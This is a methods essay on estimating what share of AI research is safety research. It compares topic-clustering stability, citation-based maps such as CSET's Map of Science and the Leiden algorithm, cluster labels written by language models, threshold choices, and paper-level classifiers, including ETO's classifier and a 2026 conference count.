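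Several identical runs don't prove that a clustering is stable. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) describes six runs on 270,929 Reddit documents with BERTopic, a package that usually combines UMAP and HDBSCAN. The researchers requested a different number of topics each time, from 10 to 15. Five runs produced the same 5 topics, with 3,956 outliers. When the researchers requested 12 topics, the run produced 11 topics and 14,015 outliers. They described the result as a single stable solution, which is hard to reconcile with that run.

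Noise was low in every run, between 1.5% and 5.2%, but only because a few very large topics contained almost everything. The researchers explained that the minimum cluster size was proportional to corpus size, so only the most prominent topics could appear. A map of AI research with five topics would be very unlikely to have one for safety, even if it had little noise.

Changing HDBSCAN's settings tends to affect the exact number of clusters more than the broad conclusions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), on how varied language models' answers are, reports 11,760 runs of HDBSCAN on 12 topics. The conclusion that there were more than two clusters held in 89% of the runs, and the exceptions were mostly runs where the minimum cluster size was above about 5% of the texts on a topic. But the median number of clusters was at least 8 when the minimum size was 15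 or less, and fell as low as 3.5 at other settings.

An overall measure such as the ARI may also barely change when a small topic disappears in the next run and everything else stays the same, because it counts pairs of papers, and the number of pairs grows with the square of a cluster's size. The largest cluster in moiri-gamboni's map has 2,844 papers and about 4 million pairs, while a cluster with 96 papers has only 4,560 pairs.

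Tracking each safety cluster separately is therefore better. The mapper finds the most similar cluster in the other run and divides the number of papers in both clusters by the number in at least one. Suppose a cluster on reward models has 300 papers in one run, its closest match in the other has 320, and 240 papers are in both. The two clusters contain 380 distinct papers, so the overlap is 240 ÷ 380, or 63%. Whether the other 37% are in the cluster depends on the seed.

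## Clustering by citations as well as text: the CSET Map of Science

CSET's Map of Science uses community detection instead of UMAP and HDBSCAN. This method looks for groups of papers closely linked by citations as well as text.

### Modularity and the Leiden algorithm

Community detection needs a score for comparing possible groupings. The best-known score is modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number that chance would produce if every paper kept its number of links but they led to random papers:

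modularity = sum over groups of [L ÷ m − γ × (K ÷ 2m)²]

L is the number of links inside the group, and m is the number of links in the whole network. K is the sum of the link counts of the group's papers, so a link inside the group counts twice. The resolution γ is often 1, and higher values produce more, smaller groups.

Suppose there are six papers. A, B and C are all linked to each other, as are D, E and F, and one more link joins C and D, making seven links in total. If the groups are ABC and DEF, each has three links inside it and a K of 7, so each scores 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179.

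| Grouping | Modularity |
|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.357 |
| ABCD and EF | 0.122 |
| All six together | 0 |
| All six separate | −0.173 |

No computer can try every grouping of millions of papers. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced the Leiden algorithm, which finds a good grouping by repeating three steps.

The program begins with each paper in its own group. It goes through the papers in random order and moves each one to whichever group raises modularity most. If it starts with A, moving A to B's group raises modularity by 0.102, while moving it to C's raises it by only 0.082, because C has more links and a link to it is less surprising. A therefore joins B. Moving C into the group with A and B then raises modularity more (0.163) than moving it to D's group (0.051). D, E and F form a group in the same way.

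In the next step, refinement, the program checks whether the papers in each group are well connected. It splits each group into single papers again and merges only those with strong enough links. This can divide a group made of two loosely connected parts, but ABC and DEF stay whole.

Finally, the program turns each refined group into a single point and starts moving these points in the same way. In the example, merging the two remaining points would lower modularity from 0.357 to 0, so the program stops.

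The older Louvain algorithm has no refinement step. If a paper that connects two halves of a group is moved to another group, Louvain can leave the halves in the same group with no link between them. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected, and up to 16% were in separate pieces.

Leiden doesn't fix another weakness of modularity, called the resolution limit, which can hide small topics. In a network of 80 million links, two groups of 600 papers each, with 20 links per paper, would have 12,000 × 12,000 ÷ 160 million = 0.9 links between them by chance. With γ at 1, merging them therefore raises modularity even if only a single citation connects them. The user can raise γ, or replace modularity with a score called the constant Potts model, which requires a minimum density of links however large the network is.

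### What citations add to text, and what they lack

Citations help most when wording is misleading. "Alignment" can refer to DNA sequences or AI systems, but papers on the two subjects rarely cite each other. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, cite earlier research in which citation maps were better than text maps at separating topics whose words have several meanings.

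Citations and text often link different papers. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) point out in *Multiplex coupling* that papers can cite the same works but apply them to unrelated subjects, or study the same subject using different references. They also review earlier comparisons. In one, on nine million biomedical papers, clusters that combined citations and text were the most accurate. In another, on heart disease, citation clusters followed research communities, while text-based topics better reflected what society needed from the research. Safety research also responds to a need, so text may be better for finding it if the abstracts mention that need.

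Citations have two other drawbacks. Few papers cite a new paper, so its position depends almost entirely on its own references. Researchers also cite people they know. In *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters*, Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2022) found a cluster whose papers used the phrase "malignant bowel obstruction", but which lacked papers that used two synonyms for it. They saw no scientific reason for this and suspected that the cluster was a community of researchers who shared a writing convention and cited each other.

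If safety researchers mostly cite each other, citation clustering may group their papers together even when their abstracts look like ordinary machine learning. But the cluster would miss similar work by people outside that community.

### How CSET builds the map

The map now divides more than 287 million articles into nearly 92,000 clusters. According to ETO, CSET's procedure works as follows:

1. Link articles that cite each other, and combine these links with others based on how similar the articles' titles and abstracts are. A multilingual embedding model measures the similarity.
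2. Set aside articles that would make the clusters less stable. An article stays in if it is over four years old and cites at least ten others, or if it is over 1,000 days old, cites at least one other and has at least one citation itself.
3. Run the clustering five times with different random seeds, and drop any link whose two articles share a cluster in fewer than three runs.
4. Run the Leiden algorithm again on the remaining articles and links.
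5. Break up clusters with fewer than 50 articles, and move each of their articles to the cluster with which it has the strongest connection.
6. Add the articles from step 2 in the same way.

Roughly once a month, ETO adds new articles to the clusters they cite most.

Fewer than 1% of articles change clusters between runs, so the CSET map is much more stable than most of the maps in the previous section. But CSET achieves this partly by removing the links that caused the changes. An article halfway between two subjects will land in the same cluster every time, though the other cluster might suit it just as well.

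The age limits matter more for safety research. CSET last recalculated the clusters in 2025, so papers published after about the end of 2022 could not influence them. That excludes nearly everything written since the release of ChatGPT. Newer papers on jailbreaking, for example, are in the map, but they were assigned to clusters formed from older papers. This also makes trends harder to measure.

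Until the 2025 update, the map used citations alone. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* attributes the change to clusters that mixed wildly different themes just because one article cited another. Toner and Acharya had found one such cluster, with 485 papers on negotiation, English classes, interpretability and other subjects, in which they could find no coherent theme. The new clusters don't correspond one-to-one with the old ones, so nobody can update an earlier count just by looking up the same clusters.

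### Toner and Acharya's eight clusters

Toner and Acharya chose their three areas (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) from published summaries of AI safety research and listed keywords for each. These included "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "inverse reinforcement learning" and any word beginning with "interpretab". They left out "distributional shift", a central problem in robustness, because researchers throughout machine learning use the term.

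To be one of the 42 candidates, a cluster needed a keyword in at least 5% of its papers, and at least half of its papers had to be about AI. The researchers then read 20 to 30 titles from each candidate, including the most cited papers and those with the most links to the rest of the cluster. This ruled out clusters on spelling correction, electronic health records and other unrelated subjects. They took random samples from the remaining 13 that were large enough to estimate the percentage of relevant papers to within 10 points, which requires at most about 96 papers per cluster.

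Eight clusters passed their 40% threshold:

| Area | Main subject | Papers | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples and tampering with training data | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
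| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Two clusters have two percentages because the main text of the report and its appendix disagree. The gap between 81% and 56% suggests that the percentages depend heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the sample. Multiplying each cluster's size by its percentage gives about 12,700 relevant papers out of 15,197 with the higher figures, and about 12,400 with the lower ones.

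The five rejected clusters had 2,775 papers, of which about 530 were relevant by the same calculation. Nearly half of these were in a cluster on data visualisation and interactive tools. Another cluster, on language processing, included work on how neural networks represent language. Toner and Acharya put its relevant share at 16% but called that figure especially tentative. Leaving this cluster out looks harder to defend now that so much safety research is about language models.

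They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. Its most cited works include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper setting out technical research problems, and *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. Citations had grouped papers with a shared concern, but the cluster also contained futurism and philosophy, and only 41% of it was relevant. Toner and Acharya described it separately and did not count it, because fewer than half of its papers were about AI.

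Another problem is that the total of 1.9 million papers in AI clusters may be too low, which would make the safety share too high. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes a classifier that gives separate labels for AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics. If Toner and Acharya used only the AI label, some clusters on vision or robotics may have fallen short of the 50% needed to count as AI.

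### Trustworthy AI

Toney and Probasco used ETO's map for a related question, also before the 2025 update. They took 13 terms from a US government framework for managing AI risks, including "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "reliability", and searched for them in AI papers from 2010 to 2021. They found that 322,209 papers (14%) contained at least one of the terms. Many of these had little to do with trustworthy AI, such as papers on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets. Toney and Probasco therefore used the terms only to pick out their 18 clusters.

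ETO counted 29,858 articles from the latest five years in these clusters, close to the 30,000 or so AI safety articles that its classifier for individual papers had found. ETO called the comparison very rough, and the similarity is probably a coincidence. Three of the 18 clusters are about fooling face or iris recognition systems, and others are about privacy, which ETO's definition of safety mostly leaves out.

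Only four of the 18 clusters match any of Toner and Acharya's eight. None of the four is about reward learning, which the 13 terms don't cover. Toner and Acharya had judged 79% to 96% of the papers in these four clusters to be relevant, while Toney and Probasco's terms appeared in only 41% to 52%. The clusters had changed somewhat between the two studies, but the difference suggests that many relevant papers don't use the expected words. The main advantage of counting clusters instead of keywords is that it can find those papers.

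The advantage disappears when a subject is scattered. AI papers mentioning reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters, compared with 958 for fairness. Because reliability is a concern in almost every field, it is harder to locate on a map than fairness, which looks like a field of its own.

### Do citation clusters match topics?

Bascur and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study of 2.9 million biomedical papers, using 10,191 of the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. For each heading, they picked the clusters containing the most papers on it until they had covered a quarter, half or three-quarters of those papers. They then measured purity, the percentage of papers in the chosen clusters that were on the subject. Suppose a topic has 1,000 papers, and the top two clusters contain 350 and 200 of them, just over half. If the two clusters contain 2,200 papers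 in total, their purity is 550 ÷ 2,200, or 25%.

The maps represented diseases best, and also did well with organisms and parts of the body. Geographical subjects ranked last, with academic disciplines and information science also near the bottom. The ranking was much the same for citation maps and text maps, so combining the two may not help with subjects that both represent badly. Citation maps did relatively better when clusters were small and when the aim was to find most of a topic's papers.

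Safety research as a whole seems more like a discipline than a disease. Adversarial examples are a specific object of study, as a disease is, and Toner and Acharya's cluster on them was 96% relevant. Governance and alignment are broader topics. Bascur and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that a citation map scattered invasion biology papers among clusters about individual species. Safety papers could scatter in the same way among clusters on robots, language models and image recognition. But this is an analogy from medicine, and nobody has run the same test on AI research.

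In 2022, Bascur and colleagues tested whether citation clusters could be used to find the papers needed for 25 medical reviews. A program searched increasingly narrow clusters and picked the best one for each review, using a list of the papers already known to be relevant. This made the test easier than a real search, but the results still varied widely and unpredictably. A review of one cancer drug had no suitable cluster, apparently because the papers had clustered around a different drug with similar uses. A review of an arthritis drug had a cluster on the right subject, but it lacked several relevant papers, probably because researchers on that subject didn't cite each other enough.

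Better software may not solve this. In *Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps by linking documents* (2024), Held, Laudel and Gläser found that maps could not have both one topic per cluster and one cluster per topic. A paper can have several topics but usually belongs to only one cluster. A paper on making robots learn human preferences safely has to go in either a robotics cluster or a safety cluster, so counting papers by cluster will leave it out of the other field's total.

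### When a sum of cluster sizes is too high or too low

The total size of the chosen clusters overestimates the number of safety papers if those clusters contain more irrelevant papers than there are safety papers outside them, and underestimates it if they contain fewer.

An overcount is likely when a subject has a few obvious clusters but researchers study it for many reasons. The three reward-learning clusters have 4,039 papers, of which only about 2,500 to 2,900 are relevant. An undercount is likely when a subject is spread across many clusters, like reliability, or is too new to have shaped them. Governance is also likely to be undercounted if only clusters made up mostly of AI papers are included, as the cluster on AI risk showed.

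Toner and Acharya's eight clusters include roughly 2,500 irrelevant papers, using the higher percentages. The five rejected clusters contain about 530 relevant ones, so the total would be correct if the other AI clusters contained another 1,900 or so. Those clusters have about 1.88 million papers, so only one in every thousand would need to be relevant. If one in a hundred were relevant, the safety share would be about 1.7% instead of 0.8%. An undercount seems more likely to me than an overcount, because the search covered only three areas of safety and deliberately left out broad terms such as "distributional shift".

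## From labelled clusters to a percentage

Toner and Acharya had only 42 candidate clusters, so they could read titles from each one. Most people mapping hundreds of clusters have a program name them instead. Someone then uses the names, or the few papers each name was based on, to decide which clusters count as safety research.

### Distinctive words

The simplest name is a list of words that are common in the cluster and rare elsewhere. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, gives a formula for choosing them. Once the BERTopic package has clustered the papers, it joins all the texts in a cluster into one long text and gives each word a weight:

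weight = count in the cluster × log(1 + A ÷ count in all clusters)

A is the average number of words per cluster. The formula is called class-based TF-IDF, after an older measure of how important a word is to a single document. Suppose A is 10,000, and one cluster is about jailbreaking:

| Word | Count in the cluster | Count in all clusters | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | 60,000 | 92 |
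| learning | 200 | 20,000 | 81 |
| jailbreak | 60 | 75 | 294 |

"Jailbreak" ranks first although "the" is ten times as frequent. But "the" still ranks above "learning", so it makes sense to remove common words like "the" before calculating the weights. Grootendorst points out that removing them doesn't change the clusters, because BERTopic embeds the papers in a separate step from naming the topics.

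A word list may also contain several versions of the same word, and it gives little indication of the papers' purpose. "Reward, preference, feedback, policy" would fit a cluster of safety papers on reward models just as well as a cluster of non-safety papers on them.

These lists have the advantage of using every paper in the cluster. Some earlier programs chose the words whose embeddings were closest to the cluster's centre. Grootendorst objects that a cluster isn't always a sphere around its centre, so the words there may be misleading. For example, HDBSCAN can find a crescent-shaped cluster with no papers at its centre.

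### Labels from a language model

*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls such word lists characteristic labels and contrasts them with descriptive labels, which resemble what a human expert would write. One of the paper's AI clusters has a word list beginning "regret; bandits; bandit problem; regret bounds", and a language model named the cluster "Multi-Agent Bandit Optimization and Crowdsensing".

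Giving a language model every paper in a large cluster is expensive, so people who map research usually give it only a few. For example, moiri-gamboni used the ten papers nearest the centre. This assumes that papers near the centre represent the whole cluster, an assumption Grootendorst criticised.

Central papers are especially misleading when a cluster is mixed. Suppose a cluster has 300 papers on reward models, 60 about safety and 240 about raising benchmark scores, and the two kinds form neighbouring clumps. The centre is the average position of all the papers, so it is four-fifths of the way from the safety clump to the benchmark clump. The ten papers nearest the centre will probably all be about benchmarks, in which case the language model will be shown no safety papers. Ten papers chosen at random would include no safety papers only about 10% of the time. If the clumps were the same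 size, the centre would fall between them, and the nearest papers might not be typical of either.

*NILC* (2025) describes three other ways to choose texts: picking central ones, ones at the cluster's boundary, or a mixture that balances closeness to the centre against variety. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) compares random, central, outlying and spread-out examples, and reports consistent performance for the spread-out ones, but it tested how well a program clustered texts. Random papers are best for estimating a safety share, because only a random sample tends to have the same proportion of safety papers as the cluster.

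### Tests of machine-made labels

Murray and colleagues sampled 15,000 papers from each of four fields, including AI, and aimed for about 100 clusters per field. To label each cluster, they gave a language model its 12 most distinctive terms, three most common journals or conferences, and three most cited titles. They tested the labels by showing an annotator a cluster's journals and top titles and asking them to pick its label from four options.

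| Field | Correct with word lists | Correct with language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Oncology | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Psychology | 94% | 82% |

Each figure is based on 50 clusters, so the difference for AI is a single cluster. The annotators were the paper's authors, and two of them agreed on only 38 of 50 plant biology clusters. The test was also fairly easy, because the three wrong labels came from random clusters in the same field and the annotators saw the same titles and journals the language model used. A label could pass even if it described only half of the cluster's papers.

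The choice of evidence made more difference than the choice of language model. When Murray and colleagues supplied only the three most cited titles, their program rejected an average of 3.7 labels per run in AI as too vague, compared with none when it had all the information. One cluster was about detecting faults in machines, but its most cited papers were general surveys of deep learning and automated machine learning, so the language model labelled it "Review of Deep Learning and AutoML Techniques" when given only the titles. A mistake like that could make a safety map miscount a whole cluster.

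In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested whether language models describe a cluster better when shown all of its papers. They rebuilt the sets of papers behind 100 published literature reviews and had language models describe the clusters. They assigned each paper to the description with the most similar embedding and used the adjusted Rand index to compare these assignments with the real clusters. For clusters based on shared references, the median score was 0.18 when the model saw every paper and 0.16 when it saw only the ten most strongly linked. For clusters based on direct citations, the scores were about the same, at 0.32 with every paper and 0.33 with ten.

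All of these scores are low, so a description is a poor guide to which papers are in a cluster. Descriptions from the original reviews scored even lower (0.05), but their writers had different aims and were describing their own clusters rather than the rebuilt ones. Ten papers was also a generous sample, since a typical set had about 500 papers in five clusters, or about 100 per cluster. The average cluster in moiri-gamboni's map has about 370.

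A better test checks labels against papers the language model didn't see. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators accepted about 90% of the machine-assigned themes on 500 random posts from the social network Bluesky. In *ProxAnn* (2025), annotators read typical documents from a cluster and then judge seven more, ranging from the best matches to the worst, which would reveal a cluster that mixes topics.

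Human help can improve the topics themselves. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) found that when people supervised the naming of topics, the resulting topics matched known categories better overall than those from automatic methods. Each person had to label only about 50 documents.

### One complete run

moiri-gamboni made the map for an introductory course, not as a published study, and the cs.AI filter removed many safety papers from it. It is still a useful example because the developer documented every step, including the full labelling prompt.

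The developer chose the embedding model, Voyage AI's voyage-3-large, because a related model led MTEB's ranking for clustering arXiv papers. The automatic search for the other settings ran at least 451 trials. UMAP was optional in the search, but the best trial used it, with 48 neighbours. HDBSCAN put about 56,600 of the 112,313 papers into the 153 clusters and left the rest as noise.

The developer also calculated a trustworthiness score for the UMAP step. This score falls when papers that were far apart become neighbours. It was 0.66, and the developer concluded that the reduction had kept a good portion of the original relationships. That seems optimistic, because a random layout would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

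The developer generated the labels with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap model that Google has since replaced. In the prompt, the developer told the model that it was an expert in AI safety and machine learning, and asked it for a specific technical category and a score from 0 to 1 for relevance to AI safety, including indirect relevance.

The prompt didn't define AI safety or explain what a score such as 0.5 should mean. Asking for indirect relevance probably raised many scores, since almost any application of AI could indirectly hurt someone. This may be why the electrocardiogram cluster got 0.80. Clusters on detecting misinformation and on finding anomalies in computer logs also got 0.80, though the research in both mostly uses AI to protect people or systems from other threats rather than making AI itself safe.

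Because the model processed each cluster separately, it also could not keep its scores consistent. Murray and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having their program compare all the labels and replace any that were duplicates or too vague. moiri-gamboni suggested giving the model the full list of labels to revise. The model could revise its scores in the same way.

### The share at different thresholds

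The developer didn't publish a safety share, so the shares below are original calculations from the cluster sizes and scores in the project's README. They count every paper in a chosen cluster as safety research.

| Clusters counted | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of clustered papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1.00 | 334 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 or more | 1,053 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.90 or more | 4,527 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
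| 0.90 or more, without driving and hate speech | 2,525 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 or more | at least 10,836 | at least 9.6% | at least 19.1% |
| 0.70 or more | at least 15,786 | at least 14.1% | at least 27.9% |

The last two rows are minimums because the README lists only the 20 largest clusters and the 20 with the highest scores. The second list includes only some of the clusters that scored 0.80. For example, it omits a cluster of 1,106 papers on fairness, which appears only in the list of the largest clusters. A separate file in the repository covers all 153 clusters, so anyone repeating the calculation could replace the minimums with exact figures.

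The same map therefore gives a safety share from 0.3% to more than 27.9%. Even changing the cutoff from "more than 0.80" to "0.80 or more" raises the share of all papers from 4.0% to at least 9.6%. The share is this sensitive because the model mostly gave round scores and put many clusters at exactly 0.80.

The fourth row leaves out two clusters that scored 0.90: the one on motion planning for self-driving cars and one of 409 papers on detecting hate speech. ETO's definition would probably exclude detecting hate speech for the same reason it excludes using AI to prevent crime. Leaving out the driving cluster is more debatable, and it changes the share of all papers by 1.4 percentage points because the cluster is so large.

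I think the fourth row is the most reasonable of the six, since its clusters cover safe reinforcement learning, jailbreaking, ethics and governance, and various attacks on AI systems. But choosing clusters after seeing how they affect the result is risky, because a mapper who expects a share of about 2% could easily find reasons to stop there. The fourth row also leaves out the 2,262 papers on explainable AI and the 1,106 on fairness, which ETO's definition would mostly include. Adding both clusters would raise the share of all papers from 2.2% to 5.2%.

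Other mappers have also set thresholds by judgement. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* chose a cut-off of 75% for adding arXiv papers to its dataset after a skim of articles, and calls this a reasonable compromise between including irrelevant papers and missing relevant ones. Toner and Acharya's 40% threshold had a clearer meaning, because it referred to the percentage of relevant papers in a sample they had read. Their total was also less sensitive to the threshold, since accepting all five clusters they rejected would have raised the total by only 18%.

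The best precaution is to fix the threshold and record any exclusions before calculating the share, then publish the results for other thresholds too.

### Noise in the denominator

In moiri-gamboni's map, leaving noise out of the denominator nearly doubles every share, because noise makes up about half of the corpus. Nobody has labelled the noise papers, so dividing by all papers assumes that none of them are safety research, while dividing by clustered papers assumes that safety research is as common among them as in the clusters.

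Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. The correct calculation is:

safety share = (fraction clustered × safety share of clustered papers) + (fraction noise × safety share of noise)

With the 2,525 papers from the fourth row, the first part is 0.504 × 4.5%, or about 2.2%. If 1% of the noise papers were about safety, they would add 0.5 points, for a total of 2.7%. If 6% were, they would add 3.0 points, for a total of 5.2%. The 5.2% total is higher than the 4.5% share among clustered papers, so the table's two columns don't set limits on the true share.

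A figure of 6% is plausible, since safety papers may be overrepresented in the noise. Anyone who hasn't read a sample of the noise should at least report both versions of the share.

### Whole clusters or fractions

The calculations so far treat each cluster as all safety or none. The alternative is to estimate what fraction of each cluster is about safety, multiply it by the cluster's size and add up the results. Suppose a corpus has three clusters:

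| Cluster | Papers | Safety fraction | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Reward models | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Computer vision | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |

Adding the fractions gives 1,460 safety papers, or 14.6%. Counting whole clusters gives 10% with a threshold of 50%, and 20% with a threshold of 40%. Adding fractions requires no threshold and includes the safety papers in computer vision, which both thresholds would miss. The drawback is that someone has to read a sample from every cluster, including those that look irrelevant.

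Using the language model's relevance scores as the fractions would save that work, but it would greatly overstate the amount of safety research. A score of 0.20 means that a cluster's subject is slightly relevant to safety, not that a fifth of its papers are safety research. In moiri-gamboni's map, the 20 largest clusters have 23,486 papers. Multiplying each cluster's size by its score and adding the results gives 12,319 safety papers, or 52% of the total. Eight of the clusters scored only 0.20, including one on probabilistic graphical models and one on compressing neural networks. Yet those eight would contribute 1,548 safety papers, more than all the papers in the map's three highest-scoring clusters.

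### Cluster size

The size of the clusters also affects the share, even if the embeddings and the threshold stay the same. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 papers on reinforcement learning includes 400 safety papers. With a threshold of 50%, the cluster adds nothing to the safety count. A setting that produces smaller clusters might split it into a cluster of 450 papers, 360 of them about safety, and one of 550 papers with the other 40. The first cluster passes the threshold, so the count rises from 0 to 450, although the true number is still 400.

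Counting whole clusters should become more accurate as the clusters get smaller and purer, but there are more labels to check. Cluster size matters much less when the mapper adds up fractions. In the example, the total is 400 whether or not the cluster splits.

Merging clusters has the opposite effect. *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (Janssens et al., 2025) uses language models to merge BERTopic topics that overlap in meaning. This makes a map easier to read, but if a small safety topic is merged with a large general one, the merged topic could fall below the threshold. A mapper who wants both a readable map and a safety share should therefore count the papers before merging clusters.

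## Classifying papers one at a time

Judging each paper separately avoids choosing a cluster size, a threshold and a way of treating noise. The oldest method is a keyword search, and newer ones train a classifier or have a language model read each abstract.

### Keyword searches

Keyword searches are easy to run and repeat, but few terms are both specific to safety research and common in it. A search for "inverse reinforcement learning" returns mostly relevant papers but only a small part of safety research. A search for "safety" returns far more papers, but some are irrelevant, such as the ones on cyclists' helmets that Toney and Probasco came across. Schoeberl and colleagues point out that the titles and abstracts of technical papers often contain only obscure terms, so a search for general terms will miss those papers.

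In a comparison of four ways of finding AI papers, 28% of the keyword search's results were found by no other method, compared with 10% of the Map of Science's. Some of the papers that only the keyword search found may be AI papers that the other methods missed. But many are probably not about AI, because keyword search also had the lowest precision on arXiv.

Keywords work better when combined with other evidence. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* describes a system that looks for AI articles using pattern matching, a decision tree and SciBERT, then merges their results with another model. In a test on hand-labelled articles, it found about 97% of the AI articles with a precision of 92%. Safety research is rarer than AI research and harder to define, so the same approach would probably be worse at finding it.

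### ETO's classifier

ETO's safety classifier also uses keywords as evidence. To build it, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and used weak supervision, training a model on labels from rough rules instead of people. Each rule, called a labelling function, can label an article as about safety, label it as not about safety, or abstain. Of ETO's 83 labelling functions, 69 checked for certain words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, publication venue or year. The other 14 depended on the article's cluster, so even this classifier relies partly on clustering.

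ETO tested candidate functions on a development set of 15% of the articles and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. Of the development articles, 99% received a vote from at least one function. The average article received 5.3 votes, and functions disagreed on only 10.5% of the articles.

The votes then have to become one label. Suppose two functions that are right 80% of the time vote for safety, and one that is right 70% of the time votes against. If safety and non-safety articles are equally common and the functions make mistakes independently, the odds that the article is about safety are:

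odds = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 6.9

That is a probability of 87%. Weak-supervision software usually has to estimate each function's reliability, partly from how often the function agrees with the others.

Finally, ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels for 70% of the articles, or about 12,500. This simple model adds up weighted features of an article and converts the total into a probability. It can recognise papers that the rules miss. For example, if papers containing "adversarial example" often contain "perturbation" too, the model can learn to mark a paper that contains only "perturbation".

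It can also learn the rules' mistakes. Rules based on dates are a particular concern when studying growth, because a rule that favors the safety label only for papers published after a certain year would build some of the growth into the labels.

On a separate validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. These figures may not apply to AI research as a whole. ETO's combined score for safety and non-safety articles implies that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety, compared with 2% or 3% of all AI articles. Precision normally falls when relevant articles are rarer. But ETO picked articles for labelling because they might be related to safety, so the non-safety ones were probably harder to recognise than a typical AI paper, which would make the measured precision too low.

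The classifier is also fairly old. ETO had built it by June 2023, when it published its definition. If the keyword rules haven't changed since, they may miss newer terms such as "jailbreaking".

### ETO's published shares

ETO has published three sets of results, each covering six years. The total and share in the last row are calculated from ETO's figures for individual countries.

| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Safety articles with American authors |
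|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% | 21% |

The increase from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%.

The last column shows that the three sets aren't comparable. In the 2018–2023 data, ETO attributes 30% of about 45,000 safety articles to American organisations, or roughly 13,500. In the 2019–2024 data, it attributes only 11,829 to them. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, so its count should be higher, because ETO's own figures show American safety research growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The count probably fell because ETO changed its data sources and its method of identifying organisations in October 2025.

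Comparing years within one set of results is therefore safer than comparing different sets. Even then, ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be significantly incomplete.

Safety articles also receive more citations than other AI articles. In the 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. Safety research made up 2% of the articles, so it received about 3.5% of the citations.

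### The 2026 conference count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of a trained classifier. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as safety research, or 4.2%. The annual share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS, which hadn't taken place yet.

The model also assigned each safety paper to one subdomain:

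| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
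| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. The six largest subdomains contain 89% of the papers. Interpretability makes up 28%, and without it the pooled share would be 3.0%.

The smallest counts are less reliable because each paper can have only one subdomain. A paper on monitoring a model that may be working against its users could reasonably go under monitoring or control, and moving nine papers from monitoring to control would double the count for control.

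The researchers also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. They found links for only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve, and for 150 of 954 in 2026. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Even so, collecting papers by asking safety organisations for their publications would miss most of the safety papers at these conferences.

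They list several limitations besides the missing preprints and blog posts. The count doesn't measure how relevant a paper is to existential risk, because they found that language models judge this poorly and that people can disagree about it too. The count may therefore include papers on narrow subjects with only a vague connection to realistic dangers.

A more serious problem is that the makers report no comparison with human labels. They revised the prompt until they considered the classification fair, but that doesn't replace testing the final version on papers labelled by someone else. Even a 1% error rate on papers that aren't about safety would wrongly add about 535 papers, nearly a quarter of the safety total.

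The model marked only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019, so it wrongly marked at most about 0.3% of that year's papers. The error rate could be higher in later years, because recent papers are much more likely to discuss language models and their risks.

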